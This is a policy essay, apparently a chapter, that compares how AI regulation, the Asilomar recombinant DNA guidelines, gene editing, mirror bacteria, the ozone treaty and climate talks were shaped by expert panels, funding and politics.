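After the email experiment, the same two researchers and a colleague surveyed all state legislators on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, collected between late 2021 and early 2022, a response rate of about 2%. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in most respects, but more of them were Republicans (65%, against 54%). They may still care more about AI than those who didn't respond.

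About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. When asked to choose between two views of AI's social and ethical risks, 73% said they are a major concern rather than that they will be easy to address. Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on when to start regulating, but their sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so they could easily have missed a real gap of 15 points.

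The parties did differ on how to act. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also 31 points less likely to want the government to build its own expertise in AI, which a public body would need for independent testing. The fact that 96% of respondents agreed AI needs careful management is therefore weak evidence of support for a code with outside inspectors.

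Jacobson and colleagues also asked whom legislators should listen to. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies such as the United Nations, and Republicans gave much more to private companies. Academics did fairly well with both parties, and on ethical questions legislators from each ranked them second out of seven sources on average. So an international code might have a better chance in a Republican-led state if professors present it than if the UN does.

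Two Colorado laws seem to fit the idea that academic testimony can win votes from both parties. In 2021, legislators debated the use of AI in setting insurance prices. Industry groups testified on one side and consumer and civil rights groups on the other, no academics appeared, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and the bill attracted some Republican votes. But the first bill affected what insurers could charge, while the second mainly restrained police and schools, so the academics may have had little to do with the result.

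These answers date from before ChatGPT, when neither party had a settled position on AI. Jacobson and colleagues think the room for agreement has since narrowed, as lobbying has become better organised and debates have moved from general aims to firm rules. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers from several states now use a private chat to share the wording of AI bills and discuss pressure from industry. Political committees that want lighter regulation are spending record sums against state candidates who favour tougher rules. The chat may spread expert advice quickly among its members, much as officemates did in Zelizer's study, but it excludes Republicans.

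### What experts want and what the public can move

In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 specialists to judge 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. They rated three highest: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. All three have counterparts in the EU code, although its drafters narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation. The specialists judged whether each measure would work and was technically feasible, not whether a government would impose it. In the survey of state legislators, only 45% would have supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

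Voters may also influence what politicians say about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets on AI with those of members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. When the public talked more about the economic side of AI, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards, but more public discussion of ethics was not followed by more attention to ethics in Congress. This timing is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would provide, since both groups may be reacting to the same news, with the public reacting first.

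*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, but most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own state. A majority that mildly favours AI rules may therefore have less effect on a legislator than a small group of party supporters who keep raising the subject.

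## Genetic engineering: rules written by scientists

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own work before lawmakers took much interest. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Many researchers protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Within two years, the scientists' own safety rules had become a condition of American research grants. A similar attempt to restrain human embryo editing failed in 2018, and since 2024 scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of a kind of bacterium that nobody has yet built.

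### The letter of 1974

Concern about genetic engineering began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. He intended to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* work. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to splice DNA from almost any source. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to help.

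*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks, since there were few data on actual ones. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. The letter thus told researchers what would have to happen before the pause ended.

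### Who came to Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg took suggestions but chose the invitees himself, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He invited about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. None represented an organisation. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers spoke about liability and regulation. The NIH paid most of the cost.

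Three working groups sorted experiments by danger. Their proposals caused much resentment, because each specialist feared that people outside his field would restrict it more than their own. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one group proposed. On the last night the organisers wrote a provisional statement, which the participants argued over section by section the next morning. When Berg called for a final show of hands, only four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

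### Matching containment to risk

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sets out four levels of containment, based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
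| Low | Joining DNA of species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting unidentified DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host organisms |
| High | Work in which the new organism could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

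The participants agreed to defer experiments that were too dangerous for any available containment. These experiments included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The conference's most useful idea was to use weakened microbes as hosts. Because they were bred to die outside the laboratory, they would be much less dangerous if they escaped. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted this approach, which gave researchers a technical way to earn permission for riskier work. The participants knew that their risk estimates were partly guesses. They called the risk levels interim and asked for them to be continually reassessed, and raised or lowered as evidence came in.

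### From a statement to a grant condition

An NIH committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year working out the details. The NIH's new director, Donald Fredrickson, released the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

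The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its money from researchers who ignored them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Canada and several western European countries also agreed to follow them. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to law partly because his agency could revise them quickly. In January 1979 it eased the rules for *E. coli* after experiments had caused no harm.

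### Why the rules took hold

Recombinant DNA research was still a small field in 1975, and many of its leading scientists could fit into one hall. They knew one another, reviewed one another's papers and mostly depended on the same funder. In terms of Barrett's theory of agreements, a laboratory that broke the rules might gain a few months on its rivals but could lose its grants. Accepting the rules also let researchers resume most of the work they had paused.

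Fear of outside control helped as well. On the third evening at Asilomar, a law professor explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the participants more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The threat soon became real. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. None passed, because Congress was divided between members who wanted strong penalties and members who trusted scientists or local governments. If one of the strict bills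 had become law, Asilomar might now be remembered for failing to prevent it.

Commercial interests were present from the start, although few businesses yet depended on the technology. The common claim that there was no money in it yet is therefore only partly true. Cohen told Stanford's licensing office about his and Herbert Boyer's invention in June 1974, a month before the letter that both men signed appeared. Stanford filed for a patent that November. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Berg knew about the application before the conference and that most researchers did not. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

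Compliance later became less reliable. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the material for some weeks before destroying it. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in those years reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech stayed within the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way because they were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA.

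It is less clear how far the guidelines applied to companies. The National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply, but Yi describes critics at the time who complained that the NIH had no authority over privately funded work. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes the guidelines as binding on NIH-funded research and influential in the private sector.

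### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) considers the omission of weapons one of the most serious. A working group had proposed calling for a treaty against altering microbes for military use, but the organisers left this out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore replied that the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise sentence, that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, which left the military question open. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological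 weapons, was not at the meeting.

Cobb is right that the omission mattered, although the organisers could answer that states were already dealing with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, had begun a secret programme to make weapons with the technique even before the conference. A paragraph from 150 biologists would hardly have stopped that programme, since the treaty did not, but a warning from the people who knew the technique best might have led governments to ask earlier how they would check compliance.

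The other complaint was about who took part. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists should not regulate the field alone, but the conference never formally discussed it. One member of the group said later that attending would have been "a set-up", with one dissenter among 150 people. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected to the next step, in which the NIH would both fund the research and police it.

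One argument for the narrow agenda is that the participants had only three and a half days and barely agreed on laboratory safety. A debate on human genetic engineering could easily have used up all the time and left the NIH without any rules to adopt. The drawback emerged later, when people who had not been consulted took their objections to city councils, Congress and the courts. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the NIH add lay members to its committee. Fredrickson feared that they would not follow the science but later supported the change because it reduced the political tension. This suggests that a small group of experts can draft rules quickly, provided that others get a say before the rules become permanent policy.

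None of the feared epidemics occurred. The rules may have worked, or the danger may always have been small, and we cannot tell which from the record. Fredrickson argues that neither the absence of accidents nor the later benefits should count in judging the conference, because nobody there could have known about them. His advice is sensible, although he is defending a system he ran.

### A summit statement and three births

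Forty years later, biologists had a cheap and precise tool, CRISPR, for changing genes inside living cells. A child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organising committee. In its closing statement, the committee supported laboratory research but called it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

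The summit thus took up the ethical and social questions that Asilomar had put aside, but it had no equivalent of the NIH. The academies did not license fertility clinics, and no single agency funded the work, so each country relied on its own rules. For example, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, while a 2003 Chinese health ministry rule forbade such work but carried no serious penalty.

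In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit, held in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. There were strong scientific objections, because doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give resistance. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

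Chinese investigators concluded that He had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the defendants had forged ethical review documents, and confirmed the birth of a third child.

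A funder like the NIH would have had little hold over someone with private money, and China already had a rule against the procedure. The case therefore does not show that any regulator would have stopped him, but it does show how little a statement can do against a scientist who expects fame for ignoring it and has no grant to lose. Detection also failed, even though several scientists in the United States had heard about his plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Some urged him to stop, but there was no obvious international body to report him to.

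The births drew political attention to embryo editing, and China responded most firmly. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime there in serious cases, punishable by up to seven years in prison. International bodies moved more slowly and had less power. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui's work but also called for a responsible path towards clinical use. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists responded in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium, under which each country would promise not to allow such births for a fixed period.

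The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile set up an expert committee, which published a governance framework in July 2021. The framework gives governments questions and tools for overseeing the technology. The committee also recommended an international registry of research and a channel for reporting work that is illegal, unsafe or unregistered. The channel would address the weakness that He's case exposed by giving worried colleagues a place to report their concerns. But the WHO cannot close a clinic or punish a scientist, so a report is useful only if a national authority acts on it.

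### Mirror-image bacteria

The third case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, which works largely by recognising the shapes of molecules. Viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning.

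The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Some, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They recommended that nobody try to create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not ask for a halt to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in longer-lasting drugs.

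Several meetings followed the warning. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted another discussion in June, and the University of Manchester hosted one in September. Like the 2015 statement, these appeals are not binding by themselves. They would have something like the force of the NIH guidelines if the main public funders wrote them into grant conditions, which is easier while no laboratory has a nearly finished organism to protect.

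### The three cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Edited human embryos, 2018 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small number of specialist laboratories | Many laboratories working with a fertility clinic | Nobody yet; few groups have the skills |
| Who controlled the money | Mostly the NIH in the United States | No common funder; He raised his own | Mainly public funders and foundations |
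| Commercial stakes | Small but growing fast | A possible market among prospective parents | Little for whole bacteria, more for single molecules |
| Chance of detecting a breach | Moderate, through colleagues and publications | Low before a birth, unless an insider speaks | Fair during years of preparatory work, lower near the end |

Control of funding is the clearest difference between the success and the failure, but three cases cannot prove that it was decisive, because the number of people able to do the work also differed. Differences in detection explain less of the outcome. Even in the 1970s, the San Francisco breach came to light through gossip, so the NIH's main advantage was that it could punish a laboratory once someone had talked.

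Commercial stakes seem to matter most over time. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on rules when most of them still depended on grants, and within two years the race to produce insulin was putting pressure on those rules. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria have acted even earlier, before anyone has a product to defend. Human embryo editing, by contrast, may be becoming more commercial. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could be done safely.

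Only a few organisations can do the most advanced work in frontier AI, as was true of recombinant DNA. But companies fund most frontier AI work themselves or with investors' money, so no agency can stop it by withholding a grant. The EU's power to keep a model off its market comes closer to the power the NIH had, though a developer can give up one market more easily than an American biologist in 1976 could give up NIH funding.

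## Ozone and climate: similar scientific panels, different political results

The biologists at Asilomar restricted their own experiments. Scientists studying the ozone layer and the climate had a harder job because they needed governments to restrict what other people made and burned, and an expert panel on AI is in much the same position. For both ozone and climate, large groups of researchers reviewed the evidence together and agreed that industrial gases were changing the atmosphere. Legal Planet's *Climate change, ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that in both cases the world benefits when a country cuts its emissions but that country pays for the cuts, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Yet by 2006 countries had cut their emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%, while greenhouse gas emissions were still rising.

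### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from the sun's ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1971, researchers had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

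*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how differently industry, consumers and governments reacted to the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a US Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers took it seriously and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays, which cost households very little. European governments had the same research but mostly settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its ministers listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a major CFC producer.

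In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on ozone research but not to cut anything. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. In 1986 a group convened by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a detailed review of the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone.

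Negotiators from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the European Community a freeze. In the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze the use of halons, related chemicals common in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Sunstein lists a 1988 report by NASA's Ozone Trends Panel among the assessments that led to the treaty. The report named CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, but it came out months after the signing, so it can only have helped with later cuts. Governments had agreed to the treaty while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole.

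### Revision, trade and money

The treaty's original text, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), contains a timetable for expert advice. The parties had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each reassessment, they had to convene panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, which then had a year to report. A minister could therefore learn from the same process how dangerous a chemical was and what it would cost to replace.

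The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds majority. The new limit then bound every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical required a formal amendment, which each state had to ratify. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists changes of one or both kinds in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999. At the 1990 meeting, in London, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. The EU's code for AI has no equivalent way to bind every signatory to a change, since a company can decline to sign an update.

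Trade rules put countries that stayed outside the treaty at a disadvantage. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-parties. It limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30, of which 10 went to non-parties, its consumption counted as 70 tonnes before the change and 80 tonnes after it, leaving its own industries less room under the limit.

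According to an archived official note from the Global Atmosphere Division, a country that had not joined was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it met the limits. The restrictions therefore targeted production beyond the limits more than the refusal to sign. A party that did not ratify the London amendment by the deadline would count as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment added, according to the same note. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer countries to trade with.

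Developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of CFCs. The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years and a loose promise of help with subsidies and credit. In 1990 the parties replaced that promise with a fund to pay for the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million. China and India joined the treaty only after the parties had agreed on the fund.

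American projections from the time show what rich countries stood to gain from the treaty. Without any controls, half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the loss would still be 49%, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing. Under the treaty, it would be 1.2%.

### Who or what deserves the credit

Haas applied his theory of expert influence to this case in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the rules by giving governments and manufacturers information and helping them write their policies. UCLouvain's chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* includes Molina, Rowland and Joseph Farman, one of the scientists who reported the Antarctic hole. It also includes Richard Benedick, the State Department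 official who led the American negotiators. Counting a diplomat as a member of the community makes it hard to separate the influence of experts from the skill of diplomats.

Haas suggests testing his theory by comparing countries, but Britain fits it poorly. The British government evidently had access to good scientists, since Farman worked for the British Antarctic Survey, but it did not act on their findings and was among the strongest opponents of cuts. Haas could answer that most of the people on the chart worked in the United States, where they could reach the officials who mattered.

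Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* credits the negotiations, as a chief negotiator's account is likely to do. Edward Parson, an independent historian of the treaty, also gives most weight to a group of American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. The final figure of 50% was roughly midway between the American and European proposals, so a more modest opening demand would probably have produced a smaller cut.

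Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts companies at the centre of his explanation. He accepts that regulation pushed firms to innovate, but argues that ozone depletion was unusually easy to solve with new technology, which gave the firms that controlled it a leading role. DuPont endorsed an international freeze in 1986, after progress on substitutes. American producers had already lost most of the spray-can market, and a worldwide phase-out would create demand for new products that they were well placed to sell. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production would not move elsewhere.

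Britain's change of mind fits this explanation well. By 1990 ICI had also seen a market in substitutes, and the European Community was calling for the complete elimination of CFCs. But the scientific evidence had grown stronger in those years as well. And although substitutes made the treaty much easier to agree on, they were partly a result of earlier government decisions. Companies might not have looked for them so soon without the American ban of 1978 and the prospect of more rules.

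### What the treaties were worth to the United States

Barrett and Sunstein think the United States supported the ozone treaty mainly because it was a very good bargain for Americans. Sunstein compares it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, in which most rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. His ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and his climate figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

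| Estimates for the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit of acting alone | 1,352 | −325 |

The agency estimated the ozone treaty's benefits at about 170 times its costs, so the treaty would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody acted. The benefit estimate depended on giving these deaths, many of them far in the future, nearly the same weight as deaths today. The United States would have gained even if no other country had followed, so it had little reason to break the agreement. Using a Canadian study, Sunstein puts the net benefit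 for the whole world at about $900 billion.

The Kyoto figures measure what the treaty would achieve, not the total damage from climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer expected warming to cost the world about $4 trillion, but they thought Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no emissions limits for developing countries. Other economists expected far more damage, but even if the American benefit were ten times larger, at $120 billion, it would still be well below the central estimate of Kyoto's cost. Estimates of that cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending mostly on how freely countries could trade emissions permits.

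Critics doubt that such calculations drove the decisions. A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting history by reducing it to an "imaginary application" of cost-benefit analysis. The timing partly supports this objection. The United States had banned most sprays in 1978 and in 1983 asked other countries to do the same, well before President Reagan's economic advisers produced their cost-benefit study. According to Benedick, that study was a "major break" in a dispute between officials who wanted cuts and those who did not. So it probably helped to preserve an existing policy.

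Sunstein argues that senators needed only a rough sense of the stakes, because everyone could see that one treaty was cheap and the other expensive. This is more believable than a claim that they studied the figures, but it is also harder to disprove. Similar estimates for Britain would make a better test, since British people get skin cancer too and their government resisted the cuts for years.

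### How scientists and governments write a climate report

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Its scientists work unpaid and review published research instead of doing their own. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* puts the scale of this work at 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments.

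Governments influence an IPCC report before it is written by approving the outline and electing the bureau, the scientists who lead the work. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau then suggest authors. The bureau makes the selection and can add people from outside the lists whose published work it knows. Under the IPCC's rules (2013), the author team should include a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. A chapter should normally have at least two authors from developing countries.

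Governments can nominate authors but not appoint them, which gives them a reason to contest the election of the bureau. Leaked documents showed American officials working to get their candidate elected as a co-chair for the 2013 and 2014 reports, according to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*.

Outside experts comment on the first full draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Two to four review editors normally oversee how each chapter's authors handle the comments. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies.

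Delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the part that most readers see. They discuss it sentence by sentence with the authors in the room and must reach consensus on each one. The authors can refuse a change that would mislead readers, according to QUNO, a Quaker organisation that attends as an observer. Governments only "accept" the long chapters behind the summary, meaning they consider them balanced but have not gone through them line by line. Apart from minor editing, later changes to the chapters must make them consistent with the summary, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). A negotiated sentence can therefore lead to a change in the scientists' own text, although they have to record it in writing.

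Approval does not catch every mistake. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes a false claim in the 2007 report that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. The claim was in a chapter that governments had accepted without the scrutiny that approval involves.

### What governments' approval buys

De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries makes states active participants and gives them ownership of the content. An example is the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, which became the last part of the summary to win approval. *Changing climate change* describes how the scientists who wrote the underlying chapter, expecting trouble, made sure they could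 back up each sentence in it. The idea stayed in the summary with the consent of the governments that had opposed it.

The IPCC's findings have had political uses that few expert reports have. Reuters reports in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that they contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and that international courts have cited them.

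But ownership did not stop some governments from backing away from a report in 2018. That October, governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait did not deny its findings, but they blocked the conference from formally welcoming it because they feared this would look like an endorsement of the lower target.

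### What it costs in wording and time

Governments' attempts to change the wording have had mixed results. At the 2023 session, Saudi Arabia wanted to delete "adverse" from a phrase about observed adverse impacts, but the word stayed after Denmark and Chile objected, according to Quartz. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change was left out of the summary after Saudi Arabia objected.

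Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, examined how summaries changed between drafts and found that revision and approval often made them somewhat longer but also clearer. Chris Field, one of the four researchers, calls approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. He had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral judge of it. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a former lead author suspects that repeated criticism leads writers to avoid clear statements. Both views may be right, because testing the clarity of the remaining sentences will not detect those that delegates removed.

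The delays have become much worse. Since 2024, governments have tried and failed six times to agree on when to publish the next three main reports. The sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, ended when the chair suspended the session. According to Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), delegates also left without a budget for 2027 and were due to resume online in early December.

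The date matters because governments will review their progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028. Many European and small-island states want the reports before then, while Saudi Arabia, China and India are among those that prefer 2029 (AFP, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026). Supporters of the later date say that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish their research and take part. This is a serious argument, and Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, has also made it. But the group of least developed countries has complained about the delay, and Zambia thinks that the IPCC could meet the earlier date and still include developing countries (Asianet Newsable, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, 2026).

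Long sessions also weaken the claim that everyone owns the result. The Addis Ababa meeting ran past its planned end, and delegates from small and vulnerable countries had to go home before it finished. In 2023 the chair admitted that the IPCC had never finished an approval session on schedule. A rule that lets any government hold up a text favors countries that can afford to keep a delegation there until the end.

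### Why agreed science did not bring comparable cuts

Governments responded to the IPCC's first report, in 1990, with a framework convention on climate change. More than 180 countries signed it in 1992, but it contained no numerical limits on emissions, mainly because the United States opposed them. The Kyoto Protocol added limits five years later, but only for rich countries. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

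Many of the countries that accepted limits had promised little. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that because of its economic troubles. Germany's emissions had dropped after reunification, when much of East German industry closed. Emissions in some countries that ratified the treaty grew faster than in the United States, which never did. Between 1990 and 2003, they rose by 13% in the United States, 24% in Canada and 42% in Spain. These figures predate the target period of 2008 to 2012, and the countries that were in the EU in 1997 did meet their joint target. Kyoto had no trade restrictions like Montreal's to penalize countries that refused to join.

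Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, thinks the comparison between ozone depletion and climate change plays down how different the two problems are. A much wider range of activities causes climate change, and countries need many more measures to deal with it. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and most customers hardly noticed the replacements. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, factories and farms, so nearly every industry has some reason to resist a limit.

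Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain and the United States, which had led opposing sides over ozone, changed places over climate. Britain supported limits on greenhouse gases and the United States opposed them. This makes it hard to argue that one government simply respects science more than the other. Costs explain the reversal better, since Britain's emissions were already falling by 1997 while American emissions were growing.

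Later science has not made the political results on climate match those on ozone. Bianet reports that UN projections for 2026 put warming this century at about 2.8°C under current policies.

### Comparing two very different problems

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Products of a few chemical companies | Energy, transport, industry and farming |
| Substitutes when states negotiated | In development, and cheaper than expected | Expensive or missing for many uses |
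| Expected result for the United States | Large gain, even acting alone | Loss under Kyoto |
| Developing countries | Later limits and a fund | No limits under Kyoto |
| Countries outside the treaty | Trade restrictions | No trade restrictions |
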